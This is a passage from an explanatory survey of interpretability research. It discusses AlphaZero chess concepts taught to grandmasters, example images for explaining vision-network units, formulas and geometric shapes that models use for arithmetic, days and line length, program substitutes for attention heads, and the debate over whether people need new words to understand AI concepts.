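Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares White to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king, which players normally try to keep sheltered. The grandmaster called the queen move useful, but said that the pawn advance "is not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

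Schut and colleagues write that this concept seems to use tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They warn that this description may not capture the concept fully, and admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. Like the caption "something brown", the description is too broad, because it fits a great deal of good chess.

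They also linked the new concept to known ones in a graph, based on how strongly concepts are related and how often they occur together. The new concept had positive links to White's space and to recapturing pieces. A player can learn something from these links about where the concept comes up, but someone who knew only that it involved space and recaptures would be unlikely to find the bishop move.

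The players' comments on the puzzles were mostly admiring. They called moves "clever" and "something new", and described one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". This suggests they understood individual plans once they had seen them. But learning a new concept would require recognizing what a move shares with moves in three other positions, which is harder than understanding why it works in one.

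### How much the grandmasters learned

With only four players, all of them would still have improved one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse. The 13 concepts are a somewhat larger sample. The players did better on 8, the same on 3 and worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept.

The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average and calls the gain statistically significant. That standard error, which measures how far the average could be off by chance, looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses making a net gain of 11 puzzles, it cannot be below about 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven that 0.12 implies. This could still be significant by the usual conventions, but it is much weaker evidence. The 13 results are also not fully independent, because each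 player contributed several of them.

Schut and colleagues describe the human study as a preliminary proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They gave each player different concepts because they wanted to try as many as possible and could not tell in advance which ones people could learn.

A more serious problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student networks had one, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then took the same final test. The improvement could therefore come from practice with this kind of puzzle. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero rejects the obvious move, a strong player might start to look for less obvious ones.

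The researchers raise this possibility but argue that top players already search routinely for non-obvious ideas, so a few puzzles are less likely to change their habits than those of weaker players. This argument is plausible but does not rule the possibility out, especially since the player who improved most had solved no puzzles in the first phase. The researchers also mention that puzzles vary in difficulty and that players may have overthought some. Dividing the puzzles at random should prevent a consistent bias in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one unusually easy set could account for much of a gain.

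Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, a partial control would have taken little extra work. After the learning phase, each could also have tried puzzles for concepts that only the others had studied. If the players had improved just as much on those, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style rather than the specific concepts.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers another explanation for the low first scores. Strong players often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they miss a critical reply several moves later. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, but the queen sacrifice that helps to justify it comes four moves later. On this view, the grandmasters already had the concepts but could not calculate as well as AlphaZero. This is a stronger objection to the claim that the concepts are new than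 to the claim that the players learned something, since nobody gets much better at calculating by studying a dozen solutions. Players might, however, learn which lines are worth calculating further, and that is hard to distinguish from learning a concept.

Even a clear improvement would not prove that the players had AlphaZero's concept, because someone who has a concept should also know where it does not apply. Every puzzle illustrated some concept, and none checked whether players would now make the surprising move in positions where the ordinary one was better. A player who had learned only "prefer a quiet move that improves a piece" might have scored just as well. The scores are some evidence that the examples met the standard of use, but only on positions chosen to suit the concept.

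Looser evidence from Go suggests that people learn from machine play on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared, as they broke away from traditional strategies. These players had years to study the programs' moves, but they could also discuss them with each other, so their improvement is weak evidence of how much people can learn from examples alone.

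### Why a few examples fit many rules

More than one rule always fits a set of examples. Suppose a teacher has a rule for sorting whole numbers and reveals only that 4, 16 and 64 belong. At least six simple rules fit. The teacher can narrow them down by naming numbers that don't belong, but some numbers are much more useful for this than others. The table shows which of three numbers each rule would include.

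| Rule | 333 | 36 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | no | yes | yes |
| Square numbers | no | yes | no |
| Powers of 2 | no | no | yes |
| Powers of 4 | no | no | no |
| Numbers below 100 | no | yes | yes |
| Numbers containing a 4 or a 6 | no | yes | no |

The student learns nothing if the teacher says that 333 does not belong, because every rule already excludes it. Saying that 36 does not belong eliminates four of the six rules, and adding that 8 does not belong leaves only the powers of 4. Another example that does belong, such as 256, would have helped much less, since it eliminates only "numbers below 100".

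The best contrasting examples are therefore close to the real ones and differ in one respect that matters. In a very good example from the bishop puzzle, two positions are identical except for one pawn, and the sacrifice works in only one of them. A player who compares them can see at once that the sacrifice depends on the pawn.

But even the best contrasts work only because the student is considering a short list of rules. If any grouping of the numbers from 1 to 100 is allowed, the three examples leave 2⁹⁷ possibilities, because each of the other 97 numbers may or may not belong. Every further number the teacher classifies cuts the possibilities in half, so 36 is no more informative than 35. The student reaches "powers of 4" because it is one of the few groupings that people would think of.

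A machine concept may not match any idea that people already have. The student will then settle on the nearest familiar rule that fits the examples, just as a method with a fixed list of labels returns the best label available. This is a good reason to teach experts, who can bring more chess ideas to a puzzle than anyone else. Schut and colleagues say they chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only experts at the frontier could learn the concepts. The risk of settling on the wrong rule is also a reason to doubt that four puzzles were enough. Schut and colleagues suggest that future students could play their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Each refuted move would then be a contrasting example that tests the player's rule.

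### Predicting an image network from example pictures

With image networks, researchers can test examples on many more people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one more strongly activated a unit in GoogLeNet, an image network. To help them decide, the researchers also showed them nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least. These were either photographs or synthetic images, which a program adjusts to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible.

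In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. Without example pictures, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. Many researchers had expected synthetic images to isolate what a unit detects, since a photograph of a bird on a branch contains both the bird and the branch.

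A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the examples. People were right 73% of the time when they saw one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when they saw nine strongly activating photographs and nine of the least activating. Both the larger number of examples and the contrast helped. Three participants said the contrasting pictures had been important to their decisions. People who knew how image networks work did no better than the others.

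These scores are high for a method that uses no words, but the test was easy because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the pictures that should activate a unit still did so more strongly than about 99% of all pictures. With synthetic images, it fell almost to chance. People evidently learn little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from the best examples of it, which is also why "words starting with b" seemed right for a feature that fired mostly on other words.

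Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether larger and better networks are easier to understand from examples. None was easier than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost ten years old. Larger networks could have been easier because they have more room to give each thing they detect a unit of its own. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, which had between 7 million and 89 million weights. Some had trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. People scored about 80% with photographs on all nine.

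*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the test was flawed. The study replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. People should then have had to guess, but they were still right 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. They could use the least activating pictures to eliminate the wrong answer. For example, if those pictures all contained corn and one of the two photographs did too, the other photograph was probably correct.

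So contrasting examples can raise a score without teaching anyone what a unit detects. The effect also differed enough between networks to reverse a ranking. The network that scored 83% in the earlier study gained less over its own baseline than the one that scored 80%.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test with no options to eliminate. After seeing examples of an SAE feature, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature was active. Clicking at random would score about 50 out of 100. People scored 86 on features from a network trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 on features from four newer networks of the same size, all designed for a wide range of tasks. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict how well people scored on its features. Features that were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand,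 as were those of networks that sort the world into the same broad categories as people.

The researchers also asked people to describe the features in words, so examples can be compared directly with descriptions. The better people were at locating a network's features, the more similar different people's descriptions of those features were, with a correlation of 0.82. This gives little support to the idea that examples can convey a large class of visual features that words cannot. But the study covered only six networks, and an average over a whole network can hide exceptions. Colin and colleagues show individual features that people could locate but described poorly, and for those, a set of pictures is more useful than any caption the participants wrote.

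People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the newer networks, even though they located those features least accurately and agreed on them least.

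## Concepts better stated as formulas, programs or shapes, 2023 to 2026

Example pictures can help when a caption falls short, but a formula or a drawing can sometimes describe what a network computes more exactly. For example, "responds to numbers" may be a true description of a neuron in a network that adds, but it leaves out how the network adds.

### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks, built like language models, to do this with 113 in place of 12. They trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and worked out from its weights how it came to add all of them correctly.

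The network places each number on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

The network stores each point by its coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0). To get the coordinates of the sum, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

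cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

Here they give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, the point at 60°.

The network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87 and 8 scores −1. The margin over 1 and 3 is small, and on a circle of 113 numbers it would be smaller still, because the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles on which one step is a bigger turn. If a second clock turned 150° per step, 1 and 3 would score −0.87 on it. Adding the scores from both clocks would give the right answer a total score of 2 and every other number at most 1.

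The main network uses five such circles. Its score for each candidate is approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where αₖ is the weight of each circle. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues used it in place of the real scores, the prediction error fell to about a fifth, so the other 5% seems to be mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, and removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

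Formulas describe these neurons much better than "responds to numbers", which is useless by all three standards because every input is a pair of numbers. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a short expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activation, so a reader can tell when the neuron is active and largely reconstruct its value. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 activations with these expressions, the error rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. The formula for the scores also meets the standard of use, because a reader with a calculator could add with it.

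A better phrase, "adds numbers by turning around several circles", would let someone who knows trigonometry reconstruct the method, but not the five frequencies. Adding the frequencies to the phrase would make it a formula written in English.

However, the formula describes one trained network, and others may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same task. Researchers call the method above the "clock" and another the "pizza". But networks of different designs can share the same idea. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in a network that does modular addition with pictures.

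### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where there is less reason to expect tidy ones because large language models learn from ordinary text. They grouped SAE features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In one group, the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle, and in another the twelve months did. Labeling each feature separately would miss this order.

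They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's. But a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about what guessing would achieve.

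*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 works out what month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not turn around the circle as the small network does.

The evidence comes from copying part of the activation between prompts. When the researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also copied from month questions, such as "six months after August", into unrelated addition problems. In more than 60% of these tests, the model gave the expected sum (14 in this example) or, oddly, that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. If the model had moved around a 12-month circle, it could not have distinguished 14 from 2. In some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after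 October, the model had still computed the right sum and apparently failed only to convert it to a month.

Most of the addition in the key layer depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers, even when the question is about weekdays. The model does represent the months in a circle, and it seems to get the starting month from that circle, but it does not use the circle to calculate the answer.

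A shape can also suggest meanings that the model doesn't use. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle were a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 and found shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

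Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving "Wednesday" halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by at most about a minute. An equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the weekdays formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words, which was common to all seven.

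"Seven separate states in calendar order" describes weekdays more accurately than the equation of a circle, which also includes all the points in between. Gupta and colleagues studied only this one concept, which has seven distinct values, so a concept such as colour may still be continuous.

### A helix for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models that add numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and its cosine and sine on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 37, for example, is seven tenths of the way around the circle of 10 and halfway around the circle of 2, like every odd number. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the nine quantities together describe a helix with four circles.

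To test the description, the researchers gave the model GPT-J a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with one for a, and measured the increase in the score of the answer that is correct for a. They substituted either the real activation for a or one of three nine-term approximations of it: the nine directions in which the activations vary most, the helix, or a polynomial.

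| Task | Real activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restores about 86% of the effect of the real activation. For multiplication by 1.5, it restores about 66%, less than the nine main directions do, so the activation must hold something about numbers that the helix leaves out. How well a formula describes a concept evidently depends on what the concept is used for.

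The account of the calculation is also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced which layers of GPT-J bring the two numbers together, which build the helix for the sum and which turn it into an answer. When they used formulas to calculate the values of the most important 1% of neurons, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real values. But they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, which they suspect uses the same identities as the clock method.

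### How a Claude model tracks the length of a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to determine whether the next word still fits on the line, although its input is a series of tokens with no indication of their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

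The researchers began with learned features like those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the labels helped little. Dozens of features looked "vaguely about newlines and linebroken text", and reading the examples that activated them did not make their differences obvious. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths. Ten features tracked the number of characters since the last line break. For instance, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

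The researchers then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe would not have revealed the curve, because it predicts the count with an r² of 0.985. The curve makes sense as a compromise, since 150 positions along a straight line would either be too close together to tell apart or need very large activations.

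The shape also makes the rest of the method easier to follow. One part of the model rotates the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the width of the line, with a small offset, so the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. Other parts do the same with different offsets, and together they estimate fairly precisely how many characters remain. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

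Removing the six directions greatly worsened predictions when a line break came next and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activation for one count with the average activation for another changed whether the model broke the line. On real data, the flat boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. Some of the remaining errors were due to the model's uncertainty about the next word.

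The best evidence that Gurnee and colleagues understood the mechanism may be that they could deliberately disrupt it. They noticed that some parts of the model that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. This led them to insert "@@" into ordinary prose, an experiment that the description "vaguely about newlines" would not have suggested. The insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, while most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

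English can express what the model counts as "the number of characters since the last line break". The geometry mainly explains how the model counts and compares. Gurnee and colleagues say that without this simpler account, an explanation can be true but have needlessly many pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". They also warn that the approach is straightforward only for known quantities that vary continuously. They relied on labelled features to explain the choice of the next word.

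### Pattern languages

Most features have no equation, but they can still be described more strictly than in ordinary prose. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for doing this. Its basic terms are "symbol" for an exact string, "lexeme" for all forms of a word and "field" for a category such as colours. These can be put in sequence, offered as alternatives, made optional or limited to a context. For example, a feature for times followed by "p.m." is written as the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m.".

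GPT-4o-mini described features of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 both in this language and in plain English. The structured descriptions were about as accurate and usually shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two standard plain-English methods. They were also more consistent. Given different examples of the same feature, the model wrote an identical structured description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the plain-English methods. Part of this difference probably arises because short descriptions drawn from a small set of terms match more often, whether or not they are right.

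Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions of 12 features and write three phrases that would activate each one and a similar phrase that wouldn't. For 9 features, people did as well or better with the structured description than with the plain-English one. One plain-English description explained at length that "expected to" indicates anticipation, and a participant wrongly concluded that the phrase wouldn't count in a sentence about the phrase itself. The short field "days of the week" also misled people. Many wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature weakly because the feature responds to days within full sentences.

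When a feature mixed many things, its structured description became a long, incoherent list. The terms also rely on ordinary words, which can mislead. A reader who sees the field "musician" would expect "guitarist" to activate the feature, but the feature responds to famous names such as Taylor Swift, and nothing in the notation corrects that expectation.

### Programs that stand in for part of a model

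Researchers can also put a program into the network in place of the part it describes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head's attention was strongest in simple stories and asked for a Python program to predict the head's attention from the text alone. They generated one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total.

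Each program's score was a version of the overlap measure used for image networks. It paired the program's attention weights with the head's, then divided the sum of the smaller weight in each pair by the sum of the larger. The best program for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. BERT, whose heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens, was harder to fit.

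These scores can be high even when a program misses part of what a head does. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, and the program gives everything to the first. The overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%, although the program misses the attention to the previous token entirely. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token. The best program for a head was written for another head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. Trying every program on every head worked much better than having Claude explain each head from that head's own examples.

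Replacing a quarter of the attention heads with programs increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Using programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. But deleting some heads also has little effect. In TinyLlama, deleting heads was no worse than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. In GPT-2 and Llama, programs did better than deletion at every level tested. The programs therefore capture something the models use, but much less than one would infer from the number of heads replaced. They also predict only where a head attends, so the model still has to compute the information the head passes on.

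Hayes and colleagues did not compare their programs with plain-English descriptions, which they argue can't be substituted into a model. They are only partly right, because researchers can replace neurons' activations with values that a language model has simulated from written descriptions. With that method, an error may come from the description or from the model that interprets it, whereas a program gives everyone the same result.

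### What notation adds, and where it runs out

Anyone can read a formula or a program aloud, so one could object that none of this goes beyond natural language. People also need words to connect the notation to the network, since the formula for the scores doesn't indicate that a and b are the two numbers in the prompt.

Notation makes an explanation precise enough to test. "The model works out the month" could describe either turning around a circle of 12 or adding in base 10. Once researchers had stated both methods exactly, they could see that only base-10 addition keeps 14 distinct from 2, and test for that difference. The result can then be stated in an English sentence. People can check otherwise vague descriptions this way, whether or not the model can report its own method.

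Formulas, programs and shapes work best for concepts with sharp rules. Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months but few other clear shapes, and could not tell whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them. For a concept such as regret, there may be no short program. A program that searches for "sorry" and "regret" would miss "I should have called her" and wrongly include "I regret nothing", and each correction would make it longer.

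A program could use a language model to decide the unclear cases, but then the hard part of the concept is again represented in a network. Boggust and colleagues in effect do this by using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a text matches a field. The ordinary word "regret" describes its concept better than any short program, because people can already apply the word to sentences that nobody has listed.

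## The dispute over whether existing words are enough, and the proposal of new ones

The word "regret" works because people already share the concept. If a network uses a concept that people don't share, they have no word for it, and if the concept also lacks sharp rules, a formula or program won't help much either. Researchers disagree about how common such concepts are. Some expect strong networks to arrive at concepts people already have, while others expect networks to learn human-like concepts first and later stop using them. Whether people share a concept may also matter little if existing words can describe any concept at sufficient length. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that people will still need new words, and showed how to teach one to a language model.

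### Reasons to expect shared concepts

A car tyre contains an enormous number of air molecules, but a driver needs to know only the pressure. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth set out in the 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, generalises from cases like this. It holds that most details of a system make no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind or machine will learn roughly the same ones.

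Suppose two agents predict the same environment equally well, each using its own hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that guarantee one agent's variable can be worked out from the other's. A biased coin illustrates these conditions. If 2,000 flips are divided into two halves, the coin's bias accounts for everything the halves have in common, and either half alone is enough to estimate the bias closely. Any other set of variables that accounts for what the halves share must then contain enough information to work out the bias. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

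Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts already converge to a large extent in practice, but say the mathematics to guarantee this is missing. Their theorem doesn't establish which concepts in a real network meet its conditions. It also concerns translation from one set of variables to another, which could be a calculation too complicated to fit into a sentence.

The forum post *Natural Categories Update* cites textual inversion as more practical encouragement. This technique uses a few pictures to locate an object or artistic style inside an image-generating model. It is good evidence that networks can pick up concepts people have, but much weaker evidence that people have all the concepts networks use, since the user has to supply the pictures.

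### How far vision and language models agree

The best-known measurements of convergence compare networks with each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who thought the things we perceive are like shadows of a more basic reality. They gave three reasons to expect this convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

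Researchers compared a vision model with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and calculated what fraction of them belonged to the same ten pictures. For example, if three of the ten captions closest to "a lighthouse at dusk" belong to pictures among the ten closest to the lighthouse picture, the score is 0.3. With about 1,000 pictures, chance would give 0.01.

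Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that some information may be specific to one medium. For example, a text may not be able to convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

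In 2026, several groups tested how much these scores mean. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large models can look similar by chance. Longer activations inflate some similarity measures, and models with more layers offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They shuffled the captions to measure the scores that arise by chance, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of the overall arrangement of the activations, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend in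 the overall arrangement, so they consider it an open question whether models increasingly agree on that arrangement.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a more serious problem for the idea that models share concepts. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car, so two models can agree just by grouping cars together. In a much larger collection, the vision model's closest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million pictures, agreement between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between pictures and text remained stable when the researchers instead counted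 the closest 1% of the collection as neighbours. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the most recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend with cleaner and more informative captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test. Agreement was above 0.3 for the best pairs of a vision and a language model, and about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But this study again used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so it supports convergence on broad categories and doesn't answer the objection about fine ones. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026),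 in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that part of the mismatch comes from the data and will persist however large models become.

Ordinary words also work best for broad categories such as "car", which need no new word. If networks differ mainly in how they arrange different cars, a short label will often identify the category correctly but omit how a network arranges its members. These studies compare models with each other, so even perfect agreement would not show whether people have the same concepts.

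### Concepts that turn human and then alien

A different forecast is that networks become easier to understand as they improve, but only up to a point. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he wrote after long discussions with Olah, then head of an interpretability team at OpenAI. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to interpret because each of their few numbers has an obvious role. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the room to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As networks improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah expected this to continue until networks reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

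Olah's evidence for the rise in interpretability was that InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Later evidence is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found no further improvement after GoogLeNet, although their test was flawed. Cammarata's retrained network suggests that better design can make neurons much easier to interpret.

The predicted fall is harder to test because the test requires a network that is better than people at something. AlphaZero is one, and some Stockfish concepts faded late in its training, which fits Olah's forecast. But AlphaZero may have replaced the programmers' formulas with better versions, which need not be alien.

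Whether a network's concepts match human ones may depend as much on how it learns as on how strong it is. A commenter on *Natural Categories Update* argues that training on human data encourages a network to divide up the world as people do, but self-play does not. On this view, systems would suddenly become harder to interpret just as they passed human level, because they would have no more human examples to learn from.

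Hubinger doubts that the fall is inevitable. He suggests that it follows from assuming the human reader has no help, and that a person working with AI assistants might continue to understand the concepts. This is plausible for concepts that people could learn with a good teacher. The assistants would help less if they understood a concept but could not explain it.

### Doing without new words

According to Hubinger, Olah also thought researchers could faithfully translate a network into computer code that people could understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. No one reads the whole kernel, but a programmer can look up any part of it. If a network's concepts can be set out this way, existing terms can express them, even if nobody can hold the whole explanation in mind.

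The descriptions that better explainers have found for seemingly incoherent neurons also suggest that existing words can go a long way.

Koepke and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that length alone is not enough. They had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for photographs, and measured whether longer captions made language models arrange the photographs more like vision models do. Longer captions helped at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares all the distances between pictures, agreement remained at 51% to 58% of the level that two vision models reach with each other. If missing details were the only problem with short captions, longer ones should have closed more of the gap.

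However, these captions describe the photographs, not the vision model's activations. A caption may mention a car's angle, its make and the weather, but the language model may still give the most weight to the make while the vision model relies on the angle. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed description of a thing does not convey how a network groups it with other things. A description written to convey that grouping might do better.

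### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines share some concepts but each also have concepts the other lacks. They suspect that AlphaGo's move 37 came from a concept that people lack. They expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection, such as what a person and a model would each call high-quality code. They therefore treat understanding and controlling AI as problems of communication, which people have often solved by coining new words, or neologisms.

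Hewitt and colleagues argue that successful words have a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little. Explanations of networks can have the same problems. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to help, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to predict its moves. A word that people keep using has probably avoided both problems.

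People can also combine words. Once they have "house", they can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" without explaining each time what a house is. Similarly, someone with a word for what a model rates as a good answer could ask for an answer that is good in this sense but short.

A new word may also help researchers avoid reading human meanings into machines. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of a text quite well, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word "sentiment" as a reminder that it stands for the machine's version of the concept, which probably differs from the human one. A marked word for "alive" in Go might have made KataGo's users more suspicious of its judgements about rings of stones. But a special name can also mislead, by making an ordinary concept look exotic.

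They argue against several alternatives, including the view that larger models will converge on human concepts. They point out that tiny changes to a picture, or one meaningless word in a prompt, can still change a model's answer completely for no reason people can follow. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, since people don't yet know how to do what such systems do. The last argument doesn't quite follow, because people can often understand a solution they could not have found themselves.

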